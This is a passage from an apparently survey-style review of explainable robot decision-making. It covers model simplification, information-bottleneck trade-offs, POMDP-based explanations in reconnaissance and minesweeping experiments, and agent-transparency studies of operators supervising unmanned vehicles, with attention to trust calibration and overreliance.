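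A robot also has to decide which facts to mention at the chosen level of detail. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* proposes that a robot driving to a dishwasher to put away a cup should say that the dishwasher door is closed and that it is going to open the door. The method can store different expectations for different people, since someone who ordered the kitchen cleaned will be less surprised to see the robot there than a housemate who didn't. In *HEXAR* (2026), a selector chooses among specialized explainers for each question, so answers about the overall plan and answers about a movement can draw on different parts of the robot's software.

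### Do simpler models help people?

*Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler* presents a framework, a user study and an explicit definition of a gap in reasoning power. Sreedharan and colleagues write Comp(M, κ) for the time an agent needs to establish that a claim κ holds in a model M, or infinity if it can't. An inferential capability gap exists when a person and a machine have different values of Comp for the same model and claim. A robot can try to lower the person's Comp by simplifying M. Nobody can calculate Comp for a real person, so the researchers use a planner's solving time as a substitute.

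Their study involved 180 people in six groups of 30. Each participant read a dialogue in which a travel planner estimates how long a journey to a flight will take, and the user asks why it can't take just an hour. Participants then chose a way to make the journey faster. One group read about the full model. Another read about a version with four simplifications, which omitted most facts (abstraction), ignored chance, left out irrelevant actions and covered only the journey to the terminal. The other four groups each read about the simplified version with one of the simplifications removed.

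| Version | Characters of text | Found a correct answer | Average seconds | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 22 of 27 | 238 | 85% |
| Chance included | 1,805 | 23 of 27 | 281 | 81% |
| Irrelevant actions included | 2,274 | 24 of 27 | 370 | 81% |
| Whole journey included | 2,429 | 17 of 24 | 249 | 67% |
| No abstraction | 3,211 | 20 of 24 | 300 | 67% |
| Full model | 4,596 | 18 of 21 | 394 | 90% |

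The simplified version saved 156 seconds compared with the full model (p = 0.0004). Some of this is reading time, since the full text has about 3,100 more characters, or roughly 500 words, which would take an average reader about two minutes. But length doesn't explain all the results. People who read about irrelevant actions took longer than those who read a much longer text without abstraction, presumably because they had to work out which actions mattered.

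There is less evidence that simplification improved understanding. Sreedharan and colleagues point to the lower number of correct answers in the full-model group, but they also kept fewer people in that group. Of those they kept, 86% answered correctly with the full model and 81% with all the simplifications. Of all 30 people in each group, 60% answered correctly with the full model and 73% with all the simplifications, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance. The average times leave out everyone who failed to find a correct answer.

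This study tests inference more directly than most of the earlier experiments, because participants had to reason with the model after reading about it. It supports the modest claim that a simpler model lets people reach an answer sooner. The full problem had only 11 actions, so the study can't show how well simplification works when a robot has searched millions of possibilities.

### The information bottleneck

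The information bottleneck is a mathematical method for automatically deciding which details to group. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) used it in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* to test whether two quantities from information theory track people's understanding and workload.

The method chooses a simplified description Z that makes this expression as large as possible:

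I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z).

X is the full set of details, Z is the description, and Y is what the person wants to predict. The informativeness, I(Y; Z), is how much information the description contains about Y. The complexity, I(X; Z), is how much it contains about X. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. The number β sets how heavily complexity counts against a description.

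Suppose a rover's survey area has eight squares, and a supervisor wants to know whether a given square is worth sampling. Each half of the area has two squares with a value of 1 and two with a value of 0. The supervisor is equally likely to ask about any square. The table compares four descriptions with β = 0.25.

| What the description distinguishes | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Score |
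|---|---|---|---|
| All eight squares | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Worth sampling or not | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| West half or east half | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second description scores best because it keeps the one bit that predicts the answer and discards the other two. Dividing the squares into west and east is just as simple but doesn't help with the decision. If β were 1 or more, saying nothing would score at least as well as any description, because a description can't contain more information about a square's value than about the square itself.

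Sanneman and colleagues measure understanding against distortion, a related quantity defined as the average squared error when someone predicts the value as well as possible from the description. In the example, distortion is 0 for the first two descriptions and 0.25 for the last two, because there the best guess for every square is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5.

### Testing the trade-off with people

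The researchers used maps of reward functions, which assign a value to each situation a robot might be in. One experiment used two grids of 25 squares. Values in the smooth grid fell steadily with distance from the best square, while neighboring squares in the random grid had unrelated values. The other experiment used 122 colors, whose values either varied smoothly with how much blue they contained or jumped irregularly.

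Participants saw heat maps that divided the squares or colors into one to eight groups. When groups are chosen to predict the values well, more complex groupings normally distort the values less. To vary complexity and distortion separately, the researchers also made groupings designed for the wrong purpose, such as vertical strips that had little to do with a grid's values.

Each participant worked with one smooth and one irregular reward function. They ranked squares or colors by value, tried to choose the best path through a grid and answered the NASA-TLX workload questions. The ranking score is the number of pairwise comparisons that a participant's ranking shares with the true ranking, divided by the number that appear in either ranking. The path score runs from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. The researchers analyzed data from 45 of 51 participants in the grid experiment and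 45 of 47 in the color experiment.

The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative number in the first two columns means people did worse as distortion increased.

| Task | Ranking and distortion | Path and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23, not significant |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth colors | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24, not significant |
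| Irregular colors | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18, not significant |

Distortion and understanding were strongly correlated (−0.97), but part of that correlation comes from how the test was scored. Participants ranked the squares from a simplified map, and the researchers scored the rankings against the true values. If the map puts a good square and a bad one in the same group, even someone who reads it perfectly will lose points. The correlation therefore shows that people could read the map accurately, but it is weaker evidence that the map made a difficult idea easier to grasp.

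The workload result matters more for a robot meant to spare its partner effort, but it is weaker. When the researchers analyzed the four tasks separately, complexity significantly predicted workload only in the random grid. When they combined each participant's two answers and accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others, the link was significant in both experiments. Workload rose by 33.5 points per unit of complexity with the grids and by 39.4 with the colors. The paper doesn't give the range of the total score, so it is unclear how large these increases are.

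Choosing a path required more inference than ranking squares. Only the shortest paths counted, and a grid of this size has 70 of them between opposite corners. In the color task, participants also had to look up each sample's color on a separate heat map before they could compare paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that lower distortion didn't lead to better paths in this task partly because some people found the best path by luck and partly because of the extra lookup. A robot that explains its route should therefore show the values on the route map itself.

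With these relationships, a designer could set a limit on workload, find the complexity it allows and choose the description with the least distortion. But the robot needs an exact reward function, and the standard calculation slows down considerably as the number of situations grows. The designer would also need workload data from the actual task, since the experiments don't provide a conversion from bits to effort that applies to every task.

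### What omission can hide

An average can hide a rare danger. Suppose a grid has 24 safe squares, each with a value of 1, and one square containing a crevasse, with a value of −1. Calling the whole area "good ground" gives a distortion of only 0.15. If half the area were dangerous, the same label would give a distortion of about 1. By this measure the first description is much better, even though it omits the crevasse that could destroy the rover. A designer can reduce this risk by giving dangerous errors more weight or by requiring the robot to mention every serious hazard separately.

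The smallest answer to a question can also leave out a second obstacle. If a rover explains only that its battery is too low to take a sample, the operator may send a fresh battery and expect it to go ahead. But the sample store may also be full. The method stopped at the low battery because that was enough to rule out her original plan. When a person intends to fix the problem rather than just understand the decision, the robot should give her all the reasons.

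Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an explanation based on an oversimplified model can turn into a lie. They therefore require simplifications to be sound, meaning that any claim their framework supports in the simple model also holds in the full one. In their example, a robot chef can't bake a cake because it has no whisk, and it explains this with a model that ignores slips and the limits of its arm. The explanation is sound because ignoring those problems only makes the task easier. If the robot can't make the batter in the simple model, it can't make it in reality.

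The same simplification would be dangerous if the user asked whether a plan will work. A plan that succeeds in a model where the robot never slips may fail in a real kitchen. The framework's soundness guarantee covers claims about limits, such as "this can't be done" or "this will take at least an hour", and the robot must not present these as promises of success. The researchers also require the robot to tell the user that the model is simplified and, where possible, how it differs from the full one.

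## Explaining decisions under uncertainty: the reconnaissance-robot and minesweeping experiments

Most of the planners described so far are given the state of the world and only have to find a good plan. A robot that scouts buildings for a human partner may lack this information, such as whether a gunman is inside. It has to estimate the danger from sensors that are sometimes wrong, revise the estimate with each new reading, and weigh the danger against the drawbacks of being careful. The partner would have to do the same to check the robot's advice.

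A robot that reasons this way may behave optimally, but according to *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017), human teammates often cannot understand its behavior. They may then reject good advice or follow bad advice. This may be one reason why more capable robots have often failed to make more capable teams, a pattern noted in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015).

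### A building that is safe or dangerous

Researchers often model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). "Partially observable" means the robot cannot see the true state directly. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and the robot's current action. For a single building, the model has two states (safe and dangerous), the robot's possible actions, and the probability that each action leads to each outcome. It also includes the readings a sensor can give, the probability of each reading in each state, and a reward for each outcome.

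The robot's belief is the probability it assigns to each state. Suppose one building in five is dangerous, and the sensor sounds an alarm in 80% of dangerous buildings and 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(danger | alarm) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67.

Out of 100 such buildings, 20 are dangerous, and 16 of those set off the alarm. So do 8 of the 80 safe buildings, so only 16 of the 24 alarms, or about 67%, are genuine. A person who remembers that the sensor catches 80% of dangers could easily put the probability of danger after an alarm at 80%.

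The robot uses the new belief as the starting point for the next reading. If the errors of the two scans are independent, a second alarm raises the probability of danger to 94%, while a silent second scan lowers it to 31%.

The partner's best choice also depends on how much time she could lose. If wearing protective gear adds 1 minute, and entering a dangerous building without it adds 10, she should wear the gear whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%. After one alarm and one silent scan, the building is probably safe, but she should still wear the gear.

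Planning ahead is much harder than updating a belief, because the best next step depends on readings the robot doesn't have yet. Suppose the robot can make four scans, choosing one of three sensors each time, and each scan ends in an alarm or silence. A complete plan must name a sensor for the first scan and for each later scan after every possible sequence of earlier results. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices and 3^15, or 14,348,907, possible plans. A person who could check one belief update on paper could not compare that many plans.

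### The reconnaissance robot

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested explanations based on a POMDP in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*. Participants worked with a simulated robot on three missions, each a search of eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scanned a building with a chemical sensor, a camera to detect gunmen and a microphone to pick up conversations, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, as did taking it off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game, and the team had to search the whole town again.

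The researchers wrote sentences with blanks, which the robot filled in from its model. They wrote sentences for all six parts of the POMDP but used only four kinds in the experiment.

| Part of the model | What the robot can tell its partner | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The doctor's office is safe | Everyone |
| State | The robot is 67% confident | Confidence group |
| Outcome probabilities | She has a 33% chance of injury without gear | Nobody |
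| Reading | The sensors have detected traces of chemicals | Both sensor groups |
| Sensor accuracy | The camera system misses gunmen 30% of the time | Nobody |
| Reward | Going in without gear is dangerous, but gear will slow her down a little | Two-sensor group |

In these examples, a 67% chance that the office is safe and a 33% chance of injury express the same belief. The second probably sounds more alarming, and it is more useful to someone deciding whether to wear the gear.

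Half the versions of the robot were always right. The other half had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. In a companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) report a 16.7% error rate, which would be 4 of the 24 buildings.

The researchers first compared a robot that gave no explanation with one that reported its chemical and camera readings. The reports made participants feel they understood the robot better, but did not significantly affect trust, decisions or mission success. If the camera found nothing, participants still couldn't tell whether the building was empty or the camera had failed. In a second round, the researchers therefore tested a version that added the microphone reading and another that stated only the robot's confidence. They recruited 220 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk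 and analyzed data from 202.

These are the results for the faulty robot. Trust and understanding are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Understanding | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Missions completed | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
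| Advice followed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |

Explanations that reported three sensors or stated the robot's confidence led to significantly better results than no explanation on every measure except the share of advice followed. When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any measure.

### Telling good advice from bad

Participants followed the faulty robot slightly more often when it gave a useful explanation. Their decisions also improved, which suggests that they had not become less critical. Because each decision had only two options, participants who rejected wrong advice always chose correctly. The published averages and the error rate can therefore be used to estimate how often participants followed correct and wrong advice.

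| Explanation | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensors | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensors | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |

These figures are approximate, because teams that had to search a town again may have received a different proportion of wrong advice. But they suggest that both useful explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, while two sensor readings hardly helped. Without an explanation, participants made fewer correct decisions than they would have by always obeying the robot, which was right about 83% of the time. Always obeying would still have been a poor strategy, because each missed gunman would have killed them.

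The trust ratings are less reassuring. Wang and colleagues report that participants who received confidence figures trusted the faulty robot, which was wrong one time in six, almost as much as the robot that was never wrong, with average ratings of 6.15 and 6.18. Yet these participants often rejected the faulty robot's wrong advice. The researchers suggest that the explanations increased trust in the faulty robot by making it more useful.

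Stated confidence worked because the faulty robot tended to report lower confidence when it was wrong. If the camera found nothing but the microphone picked up a hostile conversation, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence that the building was safe. A participant could learn to ignore its advice whenever its confidence fell below, say, 75%. But a robot can report high confidence when it is wrong if its model treats an unreliable camera as reliable, or if several sensors fail in the same way, and the experiment didn't test these cases.

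Of the two useful explanations, the three sensor readings also leave the person to combine the evidence herself, while the confidence figure gives her the robot's result. Participants did about equally well with both, but they had only three readings to combine for each building. With thirty, the confidence figure would probably be much easier to use. The third reading also gave participants new evidence, so it may have helped by filling a gap in their knowledge rather than by making the robot's reasoning easier to follow.

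The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers tested the useful explanations in the second round, whose participants may have differed from those in the first, and all 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had received explanations. But dropouts alone probably don't explain the difference in mission success. The researchers assigned 25 people to the group with the faulty robot and confidence figures, and the companion paper lists 19. Even if the other six had failed every mission, the group would have completed about 74% of its missions, compared with 52% without an explanation.

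Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, but neither paper reports the ratings. The study therefore shows that some explanations improved decisions, but not whether they took less effort to understand.

### Confidence without understanding

People who received only a confidence figure rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making almost as highly as those who received three sensor readings. Wang and colleagues find this concerning because the figure did not show how the robot reached its decision. A participant could use it to decide whether to wear protective gear, but not to find out that the camera needed repair. The researchers also did not test participants' understanding independently.

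A later study, *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), did examine what people had understood. Online participants watched videos of robots carrying out an inspection. The researchers measured their mental models (how they thought the robot worked), their confidence in those models and their trust in the robot. Explanations that included the robot's history increased trust and confidence and helped people keep an accurate mental model, but only if they also gave the context. Some explanations without enough context made people overconfident. A robot that says "I am 78% confident" may have the same effect if its partner mistakes the number for an explanation of its reasoning.

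The way a probability is expressed can also affect decisions. Wang and colleagues cite a review which found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers, because numbers are accurate, but use words to describe them to others. In a medical study they cite, people made better decisions with percentages such as 67% than with frequencies such as 2 out of 3, although they said they preferred words. Another study found that people relied less on numbers when they also received anecdotal evidence. A vivid report of a friendly conversation might therefore influence people more than a 33% chance of danger, but the reconnaissance experiment could not test this because no group received both a confidence figure and sensor readings.

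### Arrows and heatmaps in a minesweeping task

A robot can also show its whole belief on a map. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022) tried this in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, using an augmented-reality headset that projected a grid of boxes onto the floor. Participants had to find and defuse hidden mines as quickly as possible. A virtual drone flew over the grid with a sensor that sometimes missed mines or gave false alarms, and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of a mine in each square.

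The drone and its partner needed different things from this map. The partner had to reach the mines, while the drone had to reduce uncertainty. For a square with probability p of containing a mine, part of the drone's reward was proportional to

0.5 − |0.5 − p|.

This is largest, at 0.5, when the chance of a mine is 50%, and falls to 0.05 when the chance is 95%. The drone may therefore ignore a square that almost certainly hides a mine and scan one it is unsure about. A partner who thinks the drone is simply looking for mines could easily take this for a mistake.

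One group saw arrows leading to the next square where the system recommended defusing a mine. Another saw a heatmap of the probabilities, and a third saw both. *Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, a later summary by Luebbers and Hayes (2024), reports that the combination led to the best performance and the highest ratings for trust and interpretability. People with only arrows tended to follow them automatically, while people with only the heatmap stopped to think about each move. Those who had both could depart from the suggestions without doing worse, which suggests that they used the probabilities to decide when to rely on the drone rather than rejecting its advice at random.

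Participants in the study often became confused and frustrated when a new reading changed the recommended path, and many later said they would have liked an explanation.

### When a change of advice needs a justification

Luebbers and colleagues took up this problem in their treasure hunt with drones. Their system justifies a new route when the estimated value of doing so exceeds the cost. That value depends on how far the new route differs from what the player expects, both in reward and on the map. To measure the difference on the map, the system finds the squares that appear on only one of the two routes and adds up

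T = γ^d₁ + γ^d₂ + ...,

where d is a square's distance from the player and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a square next to her counts 0.9 and one ten squares away counts about 0.35. A change of direction just ahead is therefore more likely to prompt a justification than the same change farther away.

The estimated value of a justification is built from such differences, so it measures surprise more directly than usefulness. In decision theory, information is valuable if it can lead to a better decision. A player who would follow the new route anyway gains little from a justification, even if the route has changed a lot. The estimate can also miss what the player has learned by digging in an empty square since the last message.

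What to tell the player is a separate question from whether to justify the change. Luebbers and colleagues compared four justifications, each contrasting the old route with the new one.

- Overall outcome: how many treasures she could expect to find on each route.
- Next outcome: how many moves each route would take to reach a treasure.
- Full heatmap: the probabilities across the whole maze before and after the new readings.
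- Two locations: the probabilities only at the old and new destinations.

A fifth group received recommendations without justifications. Each player played two rounds, with 60 turns per round to look for 25 treasures in a maze on an 18-by-27 grid. The researchers recruited 104 people and analyzed the games of 91. They analyzed the surveys of 80, after removing 11 more people for careless or inconsistent answers. Trust and interpretability are on scales from 1 to 7.

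| | Overall outcome | Next outcome | Full heatmap | Two locations | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures found | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Moves that followed the advice | 85% | 82% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| Seconds per move | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Trust | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Interpretability | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 | – |

With the two outcome groups combined, players who saw outcomes found more treasures than those who saw no justification (p = 0.0005) or probabilities (p = 0.018), and moved faster than both groups. But players who saw probabilities rated the system as significantly more trustworthy than players who saw outcomes did, and its justifications as easier to interpret.

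The heatmap gave players much of the information behind the recommendation, but they still had to plan a route. Players who saw the heatmap did not find significantly more treasures than players given no justification. This is consistent with the idea that players needed help working out what the information meant for their next move, as well as the information itself. The evidence is indirect, because players saw the heatmap only when the system justified a change and had to read it during the game.

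Players who saw the expected outcomes may simply have obeyed the drones more. The drones gave good advice, and players who followed it more tended to find more treasures (correlation 0.77). The experiment therefore can't show whether outcome justifications help people recognize bad advice. Luebbers and colleagues warn that with less competent drones, the same messages could lead to overreliance. The reconnaissance study is more informative on this question because its faulty robot gave participants wrong advice to reject.

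Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged 3.5 for players who saw outcomes, 3.9 for those who saw probabilities and 4.2 for those who received no justification. The first group moved faster, which could mean that the outcomes were easier to process, that players had stopped thinking critically, or both.

### Matching the explanation to the robot's ability

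Luebbers and colleagues recommend outcome justifications when the robot is likely to outperform the person, and probabilities when its advice is less reliable. They also designed an augmented-reality interface that would switch between the two according to the drone's confidence. The idea is sensible, but it works only if the drone's confidence matches the reliability of its advice. A drone that overestimates the accuracy of its sensors would give outcome justifications, which are more persuasive, when its partner should be skeptical.

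*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) treats recognizing such limits as a separate requirement. Besides explaining its advice, a decision aid should alert the operator when it lacks data or when a problem is beyond its capability. A warning that the reconnaissance robot's camera had stopped working would have been more useful for repairs than a lower confidence figure.

Showing probabilities also becomes harder as the area grows. The minesweeping grid had 45 squares, while the simulated city in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Explainable Decision Support for Human-Robot Teams*, by Tabrez, Luebbers and colleagues, has about 40,000. Their method groups squares into regions and first colors each region by the number of mines the system expects there. Once the person reaches a region, the display shows the probabilities for individual squares nearby. The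 paper describes plans to test this display with people but gives no results.

Grouping can also hide how certain the system is. A region with one known mine and 99 safe squares has an expected count of 1, and so does a region where each of 100 squares has a 1% chance of containing a mine. Both would have the same color on the map, but in the first the person could walk straight to the mine, while in the second she might search every square and find nothing.

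## One operator and many robots: the transparency experiments

A person who supervises several robots has less attention for each explanation. Software proposes which vehicle should do each task and what route it should take, and the operator accepts or rejects the proposal. If eight vehicles must each take one of eight tasks, there are 40,320 possible assignments. A computer can compare them all in less than a second, while an operator can consider only a few. Human-factors researchers have studied this kind of gap between software and operator longer than any other.

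The operator also has trouble keeping track of the vehicles. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, cite research in which operators with demanding control tasks worked effectively with two drones, but even experienced operators struggled with three or more in complex settings.

### What, why and what next

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model of what such an operator needs to see. They based it on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. The model has three corresponding levels of information about the software, which researchers call an agent.

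Suppose an unidentified boat enters a harbor, and the software proposes sending drone B to inspect it.

| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing | Its state, goals and proposed action | Send drone B to the boat |
| 2. Why | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Drone A is closer, but the harbor is foggy and only B has a thermal camera |
| 3. What it expects | Predicted results, the chance of success and any uncertainty | B should arrive in 6 to 9 minutes, with an 80% chance of identifying the boat; fog may slow it down |

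Each level helps the operator catch a different mistake. If her commander has reserved drone B for another job, level 1 is enough for her to reject the plan. If she has just heard that the fog has lifted, she can see from level 2 that the reason for choosing B no longer holds. If the boat is about to leave, she can see from level 3 that B may arrive too late.

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues don't require this in their model. They suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

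They expected additional information to increase workload by giving the operator more to read, and they recommend graphics to limit this. In one design they describe, vehicles that can arrive sooner have larger icons, and vehicles better suited to the task have more opaque ones. Drone A, the closest vehicle, would have a large but faint icon, so the operator could quickly see why the software had not chosen it.

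Uncertainty is harder to display. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same change in odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. Chen and colleagues found no clear agreement in the literature on the best format. They suggest considering ranges instead of single probabilities and using graphics to compare uncertainties. They also cite an air-traffic study in which displaying the limits of uncertainty worked better than displaying the automated system's probability estimate, even when the estimate came with the logic behind it.

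Transparency in this model is meant to help the operator trust the software only as much as it deserves. If the software is unreliable, a good display should lower her trust. Researchers therefore need to count her decisions separately for good and bad proposals.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| The proposal is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

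Chen and colleagues add another case, where the operator changes a wrong plan but her own version is also wrong. An explanation may help her notice that a plan is wrong without helping her fix it.

### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with participants who directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a plan and offered a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the software's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. A participant who always followed the recommendation would have been right in five of the eight missions, or 62.5%.

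The lowest level showed only the basic plan. The middle level added the software's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a graphic. The highest level added sources of uncertainty, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. Unlike level 3 of the model, it did not add a prediction of the result.

Performance, trust and ratings of the display's usability all rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Almost all of the gain in correct acceptances came from showing the reasons. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants accepted 87% of the correct recommendations when they saw the reasons, 11 percentage points more than when they saw only the plan. Adding uncertainty raised this to 89%, but the increase was not significant. Each set of eight missions contained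 five correct recommendations, so the reasons led to about one more correct acceptance for every two participants, and the uncertainty information led to about one more for every ten.

Disclosing uncertainty may have had another benefit. Bhaskara reports that participants' trust ratings rose only when the software also stated what it was unsure about. But the higher ratings were not necessarily more accurate, since the recommendations were wrong more than a third of the time.

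The experiment tested only part of the gap in computing power. The software had already reduced the possible plans to two, so participants never had to judge whether a plan was the best of thousands. Before each mission, they also read four intelligence messages that the software had not taken into account, two of them relevant, and had to work out whether these changed which plan was better. The reasons the software gave could help by showing where the new facts mattered. The experiment is good evidence for telling operators what a plan depends on, but it doesn't show that they can follow the search that produced it.

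### The convoy experiments

Another series of experiments found that extra information could make operators less careful. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a driverless ground vehicle and a drone, while answering messages from their commander and watching for threats. When something happened on the planned route, a program called RoboLeader recommended a different one, and participants had to accept or reject it.

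RoboLeader made six recommendations in each scenario, and four of them were right. Participants saw one of three kinds of message:

- RoboLeader recommended a change of route and gave no reason.
- It added the reason, such as dense fog in the area.
- It also gave the age of the report, such as one hour.

The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, participants' maps showed events only on the current route. In the second, the maps also showed events on the alternative route, so participants could compare the two themselves.

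In the first experiment, giving the reason made participants less complacent, meaning less inclined to accept bad recommendations without enough scrutiny. Adding the age of the report made them more complacent again, and their performance and the accuracy of their trust declined. In the second experiment, the reason had little effect on complacency. Adding the age of the report again seemed to make participants more complacent, since they decided faster and performed worse.

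A participant's total score can hide this effect. Someone who accepts all six recommendations gets four right. Someone who rejects one of the two bad recommendations and one good one also gets four right, despite relying on RoboLeader less. Bhaskara compared the combined rates of correct acceptances and rejections in one of the published convoy studies and found that giving the reason raised them only marginally, while the age of the report made no difference.

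Differences between participants also mattered more in the second experiment. Wright and colleagues measured each person's tendency towards complacency and abilities such as spatial orientation and working memory. They concluded that when operators have more information about their surroundings, such differences may affect performance more than access to the software's reasoning does. An average result may therefore be a poor guide to how much detail a particular operator needs.

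The researchers suggest that giving operators more information about the task can offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation. Their evidence is a comparison between the two experiments, which is weaker than the comparisons within each one because the researchers assigned participants to message types only within each experiment.

### Why more reasoning can stop helping

Wright and colleagues' main explanation is ambiguity. The age of a report is useful only to someone who can judge what it implies. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted, or it may last all day. RoboLeader did not state whether it had taken the report's age into account, so participants who saw the age had the harder task of deciding for themselves whether RoboLeader's reason was still valid.

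A longer message that drew the conclusion for the operator might have been better: "The report is an hour old, but fog here usually lasts all morning." The experiment therefore casts doubt on adding unexplained facts, which is different from adding more of the robot's reasoning.

Overload is another possible explanation. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied participants' eye movements and responses in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*. They concluded that participants who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the most information were more likely to be overwhelmed by its amount or type. The two groups could therefore make the same mistakes but need different remedies. A supervisor who isn't checking the software may need a reason to start, while one who is overwhelmed needs less to read or clearer wording.

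However, participants' own reports give the overload theory little support. Bhaskara found that transparency did not seem to affect workload ratings or response times in the published convoy studies. Overloaded people might report more effort or take longer, but they might instead stop trying to understand the messages, which would save effort and fit the faster decisions in the second experiment. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also reports that performance fell and automation bias (favoring a machine's advice) increased as the software revealed more of its reasoning.

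Extra reasoning may also be redundant. Once the second experiment's maps showed events on both routes, participants could see for themselves much of the information RoboLeader's message would have contained.

### How general the results are

Bhaskara's review covered the five studies that had compared levels of transparency by 2017. In all five, the middle level added the software's reasons, which generally improved performance. The studies differed in what the next level added.

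| Task | Added after the reasons | Reported effect of the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with mixed vehicles | Uncertainty | No significant rise in correct acceptances; higher trust |
| Another task with several vehicles | Predictions, then uncertainty | Most correct acceptances with everything shown, but lower usability |
| Convoy routes | Age of the report | More complacency |
| Routes for a team of soldiers | Effect of each route on total resources | Worse performance |
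| Monitoring a robot squad member | Predictions, then uncertainty | Better situation awareness with predictions, but not once uncertainty was added |

The table suggests that giving reasons helps more consistently than adding further information after them. It doesn't establish an ideal amount of information, because the highest level meant something different in almost every study. In the table's second study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance improved as the display showed more information, but usability seemed to fall when the display included uncertainty. Bhaskara notes that the study did not report whether its differences in correct acceptances were statistically significant.

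The findings on trust conflict too. In Mercado and colleagues' missions, showing uncertainty raised trust, but in the study of the robot squad member, only showing the robot's reasons did. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

The results on workload are more consistent. Bhaskara found no sign that transparency increased workload, and Chen and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the benefits need not come with a higher workload, which contradicts their 2014 prediction. Perhaps a line or two of text adds little to an already demanding task, or good reasons save as much effort as they take to read, or participants ignored the extra text. A questionnaire completed after the task, such as NASA-TLX, can't distinguish between these possibilities.

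The evidence is also narrow. All five studies used simulated military tasks, and Chen was an author of at least three. Participants usually judged one proposal at a time, whereas an operator with many vehicles may face several at once.

Explanations can be given before the task, so that they don't compete for attention during it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had participants try to avoid collisions between simulated ships with the help of an imperfect decision aid. Participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it considered. This is an easy way to teach an operator what the software can and cannot take into account. But following advice more often improves performance only if the advice is usually right, so the result doesn't show that participants became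 better at spotting bad advice.

### Advice without the reasoning

Software can also help an overloaded operator by recommending what to do next. Barr and colleagues built such an adviser for search and rescue. In their simulation, one operator supervised six drones searching a town for missing people. The drones sent an alert whenever their cameras detected a possible person, and she had to confirm or reject it. She also had to handle malfunctions, set the drones' speed and altitude, and choose the confidence threshold at which their image-recognition program would alert her.

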